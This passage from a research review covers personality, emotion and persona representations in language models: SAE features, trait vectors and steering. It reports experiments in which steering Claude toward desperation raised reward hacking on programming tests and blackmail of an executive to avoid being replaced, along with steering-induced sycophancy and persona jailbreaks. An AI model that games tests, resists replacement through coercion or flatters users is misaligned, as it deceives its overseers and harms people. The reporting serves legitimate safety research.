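The team also tested the steered model's social skills and concluded that the changes match what psychologists find in people. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the score for expressive skill from 45% to 52% and lowered the score for managing detail from 50% to 41%. Other results fit less well. The creative skill score was 63% with and without openness steering, although Zhang and colleagues report a pronounced gain. The neuroticism feature made the model better at social warmth. Some scores also depend on very few questions. The organisational skill scores are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had eleven questions and that one answer would shift the score by nine points.

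### Sets of features

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, studied the same DeepSeek model but steered with many features at once. They used an SAE with 32,768 features for layer 19, which its developers had trained on chat logs. To find features for a trait, they compared text high and low in it, taken from 12,000 Facebook-style status updates that the model had been prompted to write. They averaged the activations for each group, passed the two averages through the SAE's encoder, and ranked the features by the difference.

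Encoding the average activation is quicker than encoding each activation and averaging the results, but it can miss features. Suppose that the encoder's value for some feature, before negative numbers are replaced with zero, is 2 on half of the extraverted texts and −3 on the other half. The feature's average strength is then 1, but its value for the average activation is −0.5, which becomes zero. A feature that responds strongly to only some kinds of extraverted text could therefore drop out of the ranking.

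To raise a trait, Courtis and Hu strengthened a set $P$ of features that favor it and weakened a set $N$ of features that count against it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha_P \sum_{i \in P} |\Delta z_i|\, u_i \;-\; \alpha_N \sum_{j \in N} |\Delta z_j|\, u_j .$$

Here $u_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference used for the ranking. They searched for the two set sizes and two strengths that gave the best trade-off between resemblance to sample texts and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best setting used 9 features in $P$ and 4 in $N$ for extraversion, and 18 and 21 for conscientiousness. For openness, it used 25 in $P$, the top of the initial search range, so more might have worked better.

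Two language models and a group of people then tried to tell steered journal entries from unsteered ones. A trial succeeded if the judges picked the right text in more than 80% of 20 comparisons, which would almost never happen by guessing. The success rates for language model and human judges, respectively, were 94% and 98% for conscientiousness, 92% and 95% for neuroticism, 78% and 58% for agreeableness, 74% and 65% for extraversion, and 50% and 30% for openness.

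The sample texts show the kind of writing the judges evaluated. Raising conscientiousness produced text whose narrator finds spreadsheets therapeutic, and lowering it produced one who scrolls through social media until two in the morning. The sample for high extraversion reflects its trait less clearly, because it describes the pleasures of writing a blog, a fairly solitary hobby.

The best strengths were between about 15 and 20, depending on the trait, and beyond 20 the text began to lose fluency. For example, text made more neurotic at a strength of 10 expressed worry about paying the bills, while the output at 30 included "The person talked project book".

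### One feature or thirty-nine

Zhang and colleagues control conscientiousness with a single feature, while Courtis and Hu use 39 in the same model. Neither number measures how many units the model itself uses. Zhang and colleagues chose one example per trait from a larger pool of features that worked. Courtis and Hu used an optimiser to select features, and it may have collected several narrow variants of one feature, as in the feature splitting seen in Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that extraversion is compact in the model and openness spread out, perhaps because openness is a more varied trait in people, but they say confirming this would require examining the individual features.

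*Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of two Gemma models, had already asserted that no single SAE feature defines agreeableness. The single agreeableness feature in the DeepSeek model moves the score by 16 points from one extreme to the other, while a trait vector at the same layer moved it by 38. The feature is therefore at most part of how the model represents agreeableness, so it doesn't refute the earlier claim.

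Neither study of the DeepSeek model provides evidence about when these features formed, because both used SAEs made for a post-trained model. Frising and Balcells provide slightly more relevant evidence. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in the 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and the scores fell within the human range. On the item about feeling little concern for others, the model disagreed as Tony Soprano and strongly agreed as Logan Roy. It presumably learned about such characters in pretraining, but that is evidence of knowledge about people, not of any particular feature.

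### Whole characters

*Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan, 2025) compared entire personas instead of traits. It used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output, to study eight personas in the small model Gemma-2-2B. On average, two personas shared 21.3% of their features, and each persona had between 620 and 1,369 distinguishing, or *signature*, features. Amplifying a persona's signature features changed the model's output to match that persona.

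The 21.3% is a Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two personas share divided by the number that either uses. If each persona uses 1,000 features, they share about 351, or 35% of each persona's total. It is hard to tell whether that is low without knowing the overlap between two differently worded prompts for the same persona. Still, each character has hundreds of signature features, far more than one per trait.

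Signature features were concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of 26. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for the Big Five without using SAEs. The researchers fed three models statements that fit or did not fit each trait, and the activations for the two kinds of statement were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. Part of this gap may be because activations usually grow longer as they pass through a model. A measure of separation that ignores length also rose in Llama 3, but less sharply, from 0.50–0.64 in an early layer to about 0.8 in the last. In that last layer, 7.6% of the numbers in the activation helped mark all five traits, and between 1.5% and 5.1% marked one trait alone.

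Zhang and colleagues steered with features from much earlier layers, 6 to 13 of 32. The findings are compatible, because a late feature may reflect words the model is about to write, while an earlier one can still influence most of the computation. A layer where traits are easy to tell apart is therefore not necessarily the best place to change them.

### Three meanings of "personality feature"

A feature labelled "extraversion" may detect the word, detect the trait in others, or cause the trait in the model's own output.

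Neuronpedia, a website with public pages for individual SAE features, includes some that look like clear cases of personality features. Feature 2496, at an early point in OpenAI's old and tiny GPT-2 Small model, promotes the tokens "personality", "personalities", "charisma" and "traits", and is active on only 0.007% of tokens. This is what one would expect of a feature for personality vocabulary, and nothing on the page suggests that it makes GPT-2 outgoing or shy.

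Feature 26583 in layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B is more likely to be a recogniser. One automatic label on Neuronpedia is "personality traits", but a second describes words about being belittled, trustworthiness, feelings and worries. The feature is active on 0.33% of tokens and has almost no direct effect on which token comes next, so it seems to respond to text about how people treat and judge one another. We can't tell from labels written by a language model whether it tracks a trait or just social and emotional language.

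Only steering can show whether a feature that detects a trait also causes the model to express it. Zhang and colleagues found a feature in layer 23 that was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the careless ones. But when they steered with it, from one extreme to the other, the model kept answering that it would remain calm and focused. A layer-14 feature that detected extraversion about as well did change the answers, from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm".

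The conscientiousness feature that did work is in layer 7, and nearly all of its strongest activations are on full stops. In a reworded version of the sentences, it was active in 349 of the conscientious ones and only 20 of the careless ones. Both kinds end with full stops, so it isn't a punctuation feature. Zhang and colleagues think the model may sum up the trait at the end of a sentence. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell from the text that activates the feature exactly what the feature sums up.

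Even when steering a feature changes a model's behavior, the change may not match the feature's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in a small Qwen model that activates most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature enough removed the disclaimers entirely. At an intermediate strength, the model answered like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

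### From questionnaires to conversation

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the psychological construct it is meant to measure. Steering can be judged in a similar way. If a direction controls extraversion, its effect should appear in conversation as well as on questionnaires.

Frising and Balcells tested this with trait vectors instead of SAE features. For each trait, they fitted a direction that predicts the trait score from Llama's activations while it answered as the 406 characters. When Llama had to choose the five of ten statements that suited it best, steering shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted. Steering hardly changed its open-ended answers about a difficult decision or an unhappy customer. The researchers judged these answers only by inspection, and they caution that personality may be subtle in such answers.

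Their method may also be partly to blame, because a direction can predict a score well without influencing the model's behavior. *The Steerable Self*, which compared steering methods in small Llama models, found that adding a trait's activation difference gave the most consistent results, with a judge's ratings about 25% higher at the best layer. Directions from predictors were less dependable.

The two SAE studies did better on open text, but their tests stay close to self-description. Zhang and colleagues selected features by asking the model how it would behave in a given situation. Courtis and Hu asked the model to write a person's journal, so it wrote as a human character, not as the Assistant. A more demanding test would steer for conscientiousness and see whether the model checks its arithmetic more often when nobody has mentioned personality.

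### The other four traits

A feature for extraversion should also have little effect on the other traits. Neither SAE study reports whether this is true. Zhang and colleagues report only each feature's effect on its own trait, and Courtis and Hu leave effects across traits to future work, although they expect to find some.

On the social-skills test, strengthening the extraversion feature lowered the model's scores for following rules, regulating goals, controlling impulses and managing detail. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the downsides of extraversion in people, but these skills are close to a description of conscientiousness, so the feature may well be lowering that trait too.

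Work with trait vectors also gives reason to expect that steering one trait will affect others. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made the Big Five steering directions perpendicular and found that this still happened. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports independent control of all five traits after training the directions one after another, so the interference may be partly avoidable. Interference can be severe with other sets of traits. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which studied five traits of AI agents, every direction mainly made the model more autonomous. The persistence direction raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52.

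A change in a trait score may come from a feature unrelated to the trait. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma with SAE features for background, such as wealth, education and political outlook. In the smaller Gemma model, scores on the TRAIT test moved by as much as 52.5 points, more than any Big Five feature produced in the DeepSeek model. In the larger one, the biggest shift was 7.1 points. Steering with random features would show how far a score moves when the feature is irrelevant, but neither SAE study of the Big Five reports this control.

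### Against a plain prompt

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model to be more extraverted, which also shows roughly how far its behaviour can move. Courtis and Hu did not compare the two methods, reasoning that a prompt changes the input and so makes the two texts hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that neither method was more effective overall. Steering with the feature raised the score more than prompting did for every trait except openness, while prompting lowered it more for every trait except neuroticism.

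*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar split for trait vectors, which worked better than prompts for producing sycophancy and made-up facts but did poorly with whole identities. A prompt can also override steering. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering towards introversion had no visible effect, at least at strengths that kept Llama coherent.

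The comparison is most informative for openness. In the DeepSeek model, which both studies used, a prompt moved the openness score between 40% and 62%, while the feature moved it by less than three points. The model can evidently answer with more or less openness, but that feature has little effect on it. This counts against the explanation that Courtis and Hu suggest, that openness is hard to steer because language models are already curious and inventive, which leaves little room for more.

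## Claude Sonnet 4.5: emotion concepts and their effect on behaviour

An emotion can come and go within a conversation, whereas a personality trait is supposed to show in much of what someone does. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model than Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked mainly with trait vectors rather than SAE features, which meant choosing the emotions in advance. The study can therefore show whether the vectors respond to emotions in unrelated text and whether they affect what Claude does, but not how the model itself divides up emotions.

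### From stories to vectors

The team listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

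Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions gave a first version of each vector, $v_e$. Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran emotionless dialogues through the model and found the perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which the activations varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed these directions from each vector:

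$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot u_k)\,u_k .$$

This can't remove a confound that occurs only in emotional stories. Nervous characters in the stories keep wiping their palms, for example, so the "nervous" vector might partly represent sweaty hands. To check whether the vectors carried the stories' content, the team steered Claude while asking it "What just happened?" Claude replied, sometimes in a different tone, that the conversation had only just begun, and did not describe events from the stories.

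On a large collection of other documents, the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the right emotion. A stricter check used prompts that differed only in a number. A user cheerfully reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, but the dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit that changed. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before Claude's reply. A vector that only matched emotional vocabulary would not respond to the dose. The user isn't terrified either, so the vector must be tracking the danger of the situation or the alarm that a sensible reply would express.

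### What Claude would rather do

To test whether the vectors affect Claude's choices, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities and had Claude choose between two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are best known from chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into spreadsheets 1374, and defrauding elderly people 583.

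The team also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the vectors activated on the words describing the activity. Activities with higher scores tended to activate the "blissful" vector more (correlation 0.71) and the "hostile" vector less (−0.74).

Next, the researchers added one emotion vector to Claude's activations on the descriptions of half the activities and had it choose again. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. A 212-point lead on the Elo scale used in chess means winning about 77% of the time. Across the 35 emotions they tested, vectors that had tracked Claude's preferences more closely also shifted them more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

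Some of the 212 points may come from Claude misreading the options, because the steering was strong. The added vector was half the length of a typical activation. When the team steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked Claude to describe defrauding the elderly, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, Claude's answer left out the fraud and described making someone's day brighter.

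Much of the effect also seems to depend on whether an emotion is pleasant. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more positively its vector correlated with preference (r = 0.76). Some activities did not fit the overall pattern. Openly admitting uncertainty scored highest but barely activated "blissful". Working on something boring activated it nearly six times as strongly but scored low.

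### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often arrange emotions by *valence*, or how pleasant they are, and *arousal*, or how intense they are. Terror and melancholy are both unpleasant, but terror is more intense. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 vectors differ most. The first direction accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene, reflective states from anger and playfulness. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along the first direction correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and position along the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

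The team does not find this surprising and expects that much simpler models of word meaning would give a similar result. The result still bears on whether emotions are built from smaller parts. The two directions together account for only 41% of the variance, so "angry" seems to be more than a combination of unpleasantness and intensity. Fear is also unpleasant and intense, yet the team's clustering puts it in a different group from anger.

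*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports steering in twelve directions around the circle formed by the valence and arousal axes. Steering along the arousal axis made answers to neutral prompts more or less intense, with little effect on how pleasant they were. Valence was harder to isolate, because steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant writing also made it more intense. People also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, so this side effect may reflect how emotional language works.

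### The emotion of the moment

The emotion vectors in Claude follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, no matter whose emotion it is. A person who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When an overexcited user greeted Claude, the "happy" vector was active on both the user's message and Claude's reply, but "calm" was active only on the reply.

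The team tested this with eight messages to which Claude's reaction should differ from the user's mood, such as a user boasting about putting all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was barely correlated with their activity just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). Activity during the reply correlated more strongly with activity just before it (r = 0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). A vector can also become active again when the text refers back to a person. If a text mentions a calm friend and later refers to her as "her", the "calm" vector's activity rises again at that word.

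This makes sense for a network that learned to predict text. A character's mood often has no bearing on the next word while someone else is talking. The model doesn't need to keep the mood active, because a mechanism called *attention* lets it retrieve information from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant. Claude can therefore seem worried throughout a conversation without any lasting state of worry, as the model keeps retrieving the same concept.

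Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a character felt, including in dialogues where the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On new examples of the same kinds, the classifier was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting emotional state might still exist in a form that this method can't detect.

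The team found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. Steering with the "other speaker is afraid" vector made Claude offer reassurance, and steering with the "other speaker is angry" vector made it apologise. Neither set of vectors is specific to Claude or to users, since dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar ones. The model apparently represents the Assistant's emotions in the same way as anyone else's.

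### Cheating and blackmail

The researchers next tested *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a test without doing what the test is meant to check. They gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one task, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The lists in the tests happen to be evenly spaced, so a formula gives their sums almost instantly, but it gives wrong answers for most other lists. Claude can use the formula anyway or admit that the requirement is unrealistic.

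In another test, Claude plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex reads that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to replace it with another AI system, and that Kyle is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognises that this is a test. They note in their plain-language summary that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

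| Behaviour | Vector | Strength | Steering away | No steering | Steering towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | desperate | 0.05 | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, one scenario | calm | 0.05 | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Reward hacking, list task | desperate | 0.05 | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Reward hacking, list task | calm | 0.05 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Reward hacking, all seven tasks | desperate | 0.1 | about 5% | – | about 70% |
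| Reward hacking, all seven tasks | calm | 0.1 | about 65% | – | about 10% |

These effects are large given how weak the steering was. Its strength was a tenth to a fifth of that used in the preference experiment, so it is less likely to have worked by garbling what Claude read. Claude's reasoning about the blackmail also stayed coherent enough to follow. With "desperate" strengthened, it concluded that threatening Kyle was its only chance to survive.

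Unpleasantness alone can't explain the results, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common. A little anger increased blackmail, but at a strength of 0.1 the anger led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten Kyle with. Making Claude less nervous also increased blackmail, and its reasoning then showed few moral reservations. These differences suggest that the vectors carry some information about how each emotion affects people's decisions, as well as how pleasant it is.

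The tone of Claude's reasoning did not always show what was causing its behaviour. When the team steered away from "calm", Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards "desperate" led to just as much cheating on the list task, but the reasoning in the printed example was methodical and showed no clear sign of emotion. The researchers worry that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to conceal them, leaving the underlying representations in place.

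Anger can also be present in a situation without anyone expressing it. When Claude drafted the blackmail email in polite business language, the ordinary "angry" vector was only weakly active. A different vector was active, one the team had built from dialogues where a character hides anger behind another emotion. The team thinks such vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion, as when someone says "I'm fine". Steering with them had little or no effect on blackmail, which suggests that they don't represent suppressed rage in Claude.

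### Warmth and flattery

Steering towards "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, but it also made Claude more sycophantic, as did steering towards "happy" or "loving". Steering away from these concepts made Claude harsher.

In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. When steered toward "loving" at a strength of 0.1, Claude praised the user's gift and invited them to paint scenes of hope. Steering away from "loving" gave a blunter version of the usual answer. Steering away from "calm" made Claude swear, diagnose the user with psychosis and order them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. A developer therefore can't simply steer toward pleasant emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the manner of a trusted adviser,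 who can disagree warmly.

### Before and after post-training

To see what post-training changes, the team ran the base model and the finished Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts and measured the same vectors just before each reply. The two models' activity had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training strengthened "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and weakened "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". These changes were nearly the same on both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), so the Assistant became more subdued even on neutral topics.

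Post-training also changed the model's replies, apparently making the Assistant more melancholy about its own situation. Asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base model answered that it would accept the decision and had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the post-trained model said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". One would not expect this change if developers had simply trained the model to sound cheerful.

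This is better evidence about the origin of the emotion directions than the Claude 3 Sonnet study offered, because it includes the base model. If post-training had created these directions, we would not expect the base model to show such a similar pattern. But the team assumed that each vector means the same thing in both models and did not look for directions that post-training might have added. The study also compared only two stages, so it can't show when in pretraining the directions formed.

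Directions learned in pretraining may not come only from human stories. In its reply about retirement, the base model already described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so its pretraining text presumably included writing about such assistants, or even by them.

### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. Their experiments support the causal claim that desperation led Claude to cheat, in the sense that strengthening the direction for desperation made cheating more common, but they don't show whether Claude experiences anything.

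The team points out several differences from human emotion. Claude has no racing heart or stress hormones, and the same vectors represent the emotions of Claude, the user and characters in stories. The lack of a lasting mood is harder to interpret, because a model that can look back at earlier text may not need one. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

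### Emotion features in open models

SAEs could show which emotions a model separates by itself, but the researchers who have used them also start from a list of emotions. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 26 emotions, with up to ten associated words for each, and collected every SAE feature that these words activated in post-trained Gemma and Llama models.

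This selection is very broad. "Fear" alone has 986 features in Gemma, and the 26 emotions together have 8,249 in English, about half the dictionary, so many of these features must also respond to things other than emotion. For steering, the team narrowed "fear" down to 45 features. They asked the models for sentences about neutral words, and a separate classifier found more of the intended emotion as the steering grew stronger. When they steered Gemma towards anger, it called a moving painting "an insult".

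Wu and colleagues also found valence and arousal, but the method they used to arrange the words in space had access to the emotion labels, so the arrangement did not come from the SAE alone. In a more independent test, they used SAE features to predict human ratings of over 13,000 English and 11,000 Chinese words. Features on the emotion lists for both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the entire SAE dictionary did, and better than features on neither list. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. In the Claude study, too, valence matched human ratings more closely than arousal did.

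In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used a stricter definition of an emotion feature. They gave seven Gemma and Llama models personal accounts of emotional events and had them choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. A feature counted only if removing it changed the score of the right word much more than the scores of the others. This left about 251 features per model across all layers, or roughly three per layer for each emotion.

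The six emotions differ in how many features they need. Fear relies on a few features with strong effects, while disgust is spread over more features with weaker effects. The disgust features also tend to be active together with the anger features (r = 0.48). When Shu and colleagues copied disgust features from one text's activations into another's, the model often answered "anger" instead of "disgust". They acknowledge that the labels may partly explain this confusion, since people often feel both emotions at once.

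They also found signs that some emotions have subtypes. In some models, the texts that activate joy features fall into two groups, one about good company and the other about achievements and rewards. Disgust sometimes divides into revulsion at physical contamination and revulsion at people's conduct. A trait vector averages over such differences, so Claude may have similar subtypes that the study of its emotions could not detect.

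The agreement with Claude is therefore only partial. The Claude study's clustering groups "disgusted" with fear, shock and overwhelm, but "contemptuous" and "scornful" with anger. The studies could place disgust differently because there are two kinds of it, or because of the method, since a model with only six words to choose from may use "anger" for contempt.

Shu and colleagues directly compared steering with features to steering with emotion vectors. They learned a separate multiplier for each selected feature, which raised the average F1 score (an accuracy measure on a 0–1 scale) from 0.60 to 0.70. Steering with emotion vectors reached about 0.66. The difference is small, and the task was only to name an emotion. Nobody has shown that steering the same features would make one of these models cheat or threaten someone.

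The seven models include the base and post-trained versions of two Gemma 3 models, and the features affected the answers in all of them. This supports the view that models acquire such features in pretraining, at least for recognising emotions in other people's writing.

### Depression and mania

Some researchers have studied disorders as well as emotions. According to one psychiatric theory, depression is a network of symptoms that sustain each other, as when guilt leads to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, tested whether twelve open models contain such a network. They chose twelve symptoms in six opposing pairs, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity, and trained an SAE whose first twelve features had to match labels for those symptoms. These features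 are thus closer to trait vectors than to ordinary SAE features.

The models answered 30 questions about the symptoms over 50 rounds. In each round, a model rewrote every answer after seeing only the other 29 answers from the round before. For the first 25 rounds, the team steered the model with one symptom. Related symptoms also became active, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. Depressive symptoms mostly activated one another, and so did manic ones.

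An instruction to respond normally was also less effective when several symptoms were active. It usually worked with one active symptom, but with several, Qwen3-32B, the main model studied, still described itself as "unworthy of positive experience". Combining symptoms weakened the instruction's effect more in larger models, although larger models followed the instruction better overall.

Lee and colleagues had picked symptoms that form opposites, which makes the two clusters less surprising. The symptoms persist only because the answers from one round become the prompt for the next, so a model that has written 30 gloomy answers has a gloomy document to continue. This fits the finding in Claude that emotions can recur through the text without a lasting internal state.

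Lee and colleagues consider whether the models are just keeping their answers consistent. They argue that a single symptom should then be harder to correct than a mixture, because it makes the text more coherent, and they found this in most of the smallest models but no others. One could equally argue that guilt, low mood and self-doubt together describe a depressed character more fully than guilt alone, which would make a model more likely to stay in character. The researchers consider personas too loosely defined to test, but their results do not rule out this explanation. They do not claim that the models feel distress.

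## Gemma and Llama: which features make up the Assistant and its roles

Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses much the same emotion vectors for every speaker, so these vectors cannot explain what sets the Assistant apart from the other characters a model can write. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this difference by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and seeing where the Assistant fell among them. The roles ranged from consultant and teacher to ghost, leviathan and swarm.

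### The Assistant among 275 roles

For each role, the models answered 240 questions under each of five prompts. One question was how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed answers that ignored the role and separated those that played it fully from those in which the model still called itself an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, then looked for the perpendicular directions along which these vectors differ most.

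The first direction was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The team then added the default Assistant, using answers the model gave without a role. On a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the Assistant was only 0.03 from the end. On the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end. The team found the directions from the role vectors alone, so the Assistant's position was not built in. However, some of those vectors came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, which may have made likeness to the Assistant account for more of the variation than it otherwise would.

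The *Assistant Axis* is a trait vector for being the Assistant. It is the average activation over the default answers minus the average over the roles the model played fully. It is similar to the first direction of variation (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer).

To test what the axis does, the team chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually accept these roles but still describe themselves as AI. When the team steered them away from the Assistant, Qwen described itself as an economist born in São Paulo and as a debugger named Alex Carter with over a decade of experience, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

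Steering towards the Assistant made models much more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which otherwise worked 65% to 89% of the time. Anthropic warns in its summary of the work that constant steering could reduce a model's abilities, so the team also tried *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the activation has moved too far from the Assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

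Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed for $h\cdot v$. If $h\cdot v$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $3v$, and if $h\cdot v$ is already above 5, it changes nothing. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

### The axis before post-training

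Lu and colleagues looked for the axis in base models in two ways. First, they ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base model and repeated the analysis. The first direction was almost the same in both models (cosine similarity 0.93), and the two vectors for any given role were nearly identical (above 0.99). Some similarity is expected, because both models processed the same text. The result shows that the base model represents the difference between a bard's answer and a consultant's, but not that this difference affects what it writes.

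In the second test, the team took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to continuations that more often described therapists and consultants, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the opening was "I would describe myself as", the people described were friendlier and kinder. They were also less outgoing and less anxious in Gemma's continuations, and less curious and less creative in Llama's.

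This axis has orderly effects in a base model, which has not been through post-training. That would be hard to explain if post-training had created the axis from nothing. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters, and that associations such as being an AI are added later. Their evidence about its origin is stronger than what most trait studies offer, because it comes from changing a base model's behaviour.

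The axis can't show what a character consists of, though. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on it.

### From tens of thousands of features to a few hundred

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to break speakers into features. The study covered layers 9, 17 and 22 of the 34 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained model from Google. The model wrote as the default Assistant, in an assigned role, and as the author of a story. The roles were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and Poppy, a dog.

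For the Assistant and the roles, the researchers rewrote 100 everyday messages to express 25 emotions, directed at the model, at the user or at someone else. For the stories, they asked for a story about a character who feels one of these emotions. This gave 42,500 samples, each with a 50-token output. They recorded features on the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, on "you" in the user's message, and on "I" in the output, because they expected information about the speaker to collect there.

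At the three layers, 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 features were active at these positions. Danilov and colleagues first removed features that were rarely active. Next, they removed features that were about equally common everywhere, using the entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{s=1}^{6}p_s\ln p_s .$$

The six categories are the Assistant, the four roles and the stories. The value $p_s$ is the percentage of samples in category $s$ on which the feature is active, divided by the sum of the six percentages. A feature that is equally common in all six categories scores 1, and the team dropped features that scored above 0.95. They also dropped features between the turns that disappeared when they reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "You're".

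Finally, they steered with each remaining feature in both directions on twelve new prompts, four per setting, and had another model, Qwen-3.7 Max, describe the effect. They kept a feature if the effect appeared in at least ten of the twelve outputs for at least two of the six combinations of setting and direction. That left 108, 225 and 196 features, which the team sorted by their effect on the text.

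| Class | Effect of strengthening it | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | more vivid, literary writing | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | a manner, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | a subject, such as animals or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | the Assistant's habits or identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The remaining features mostly affect punctuation and grammar or have no consistent effect. The difference between tone and concept features is clearest in Lyra, an elven archivist used as a test character. A feature for a childlike tone made Lyra describe a library bigger than a hundred mountains, while a concept feature for body parts made Lyra the archivist of the "Upper Torse".

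### What the roles keep

The Assistant-inducing features come in three kinds. Four features at layer 9 make the Assistant interrupt and discuss how to play Lyra instead of playing her. Others give a role one of the Assistant's habits, such as asking whether there are any questions. The third kind makes a character describe itself as an AI. The table shows how often four of these features were active.

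| Feature | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
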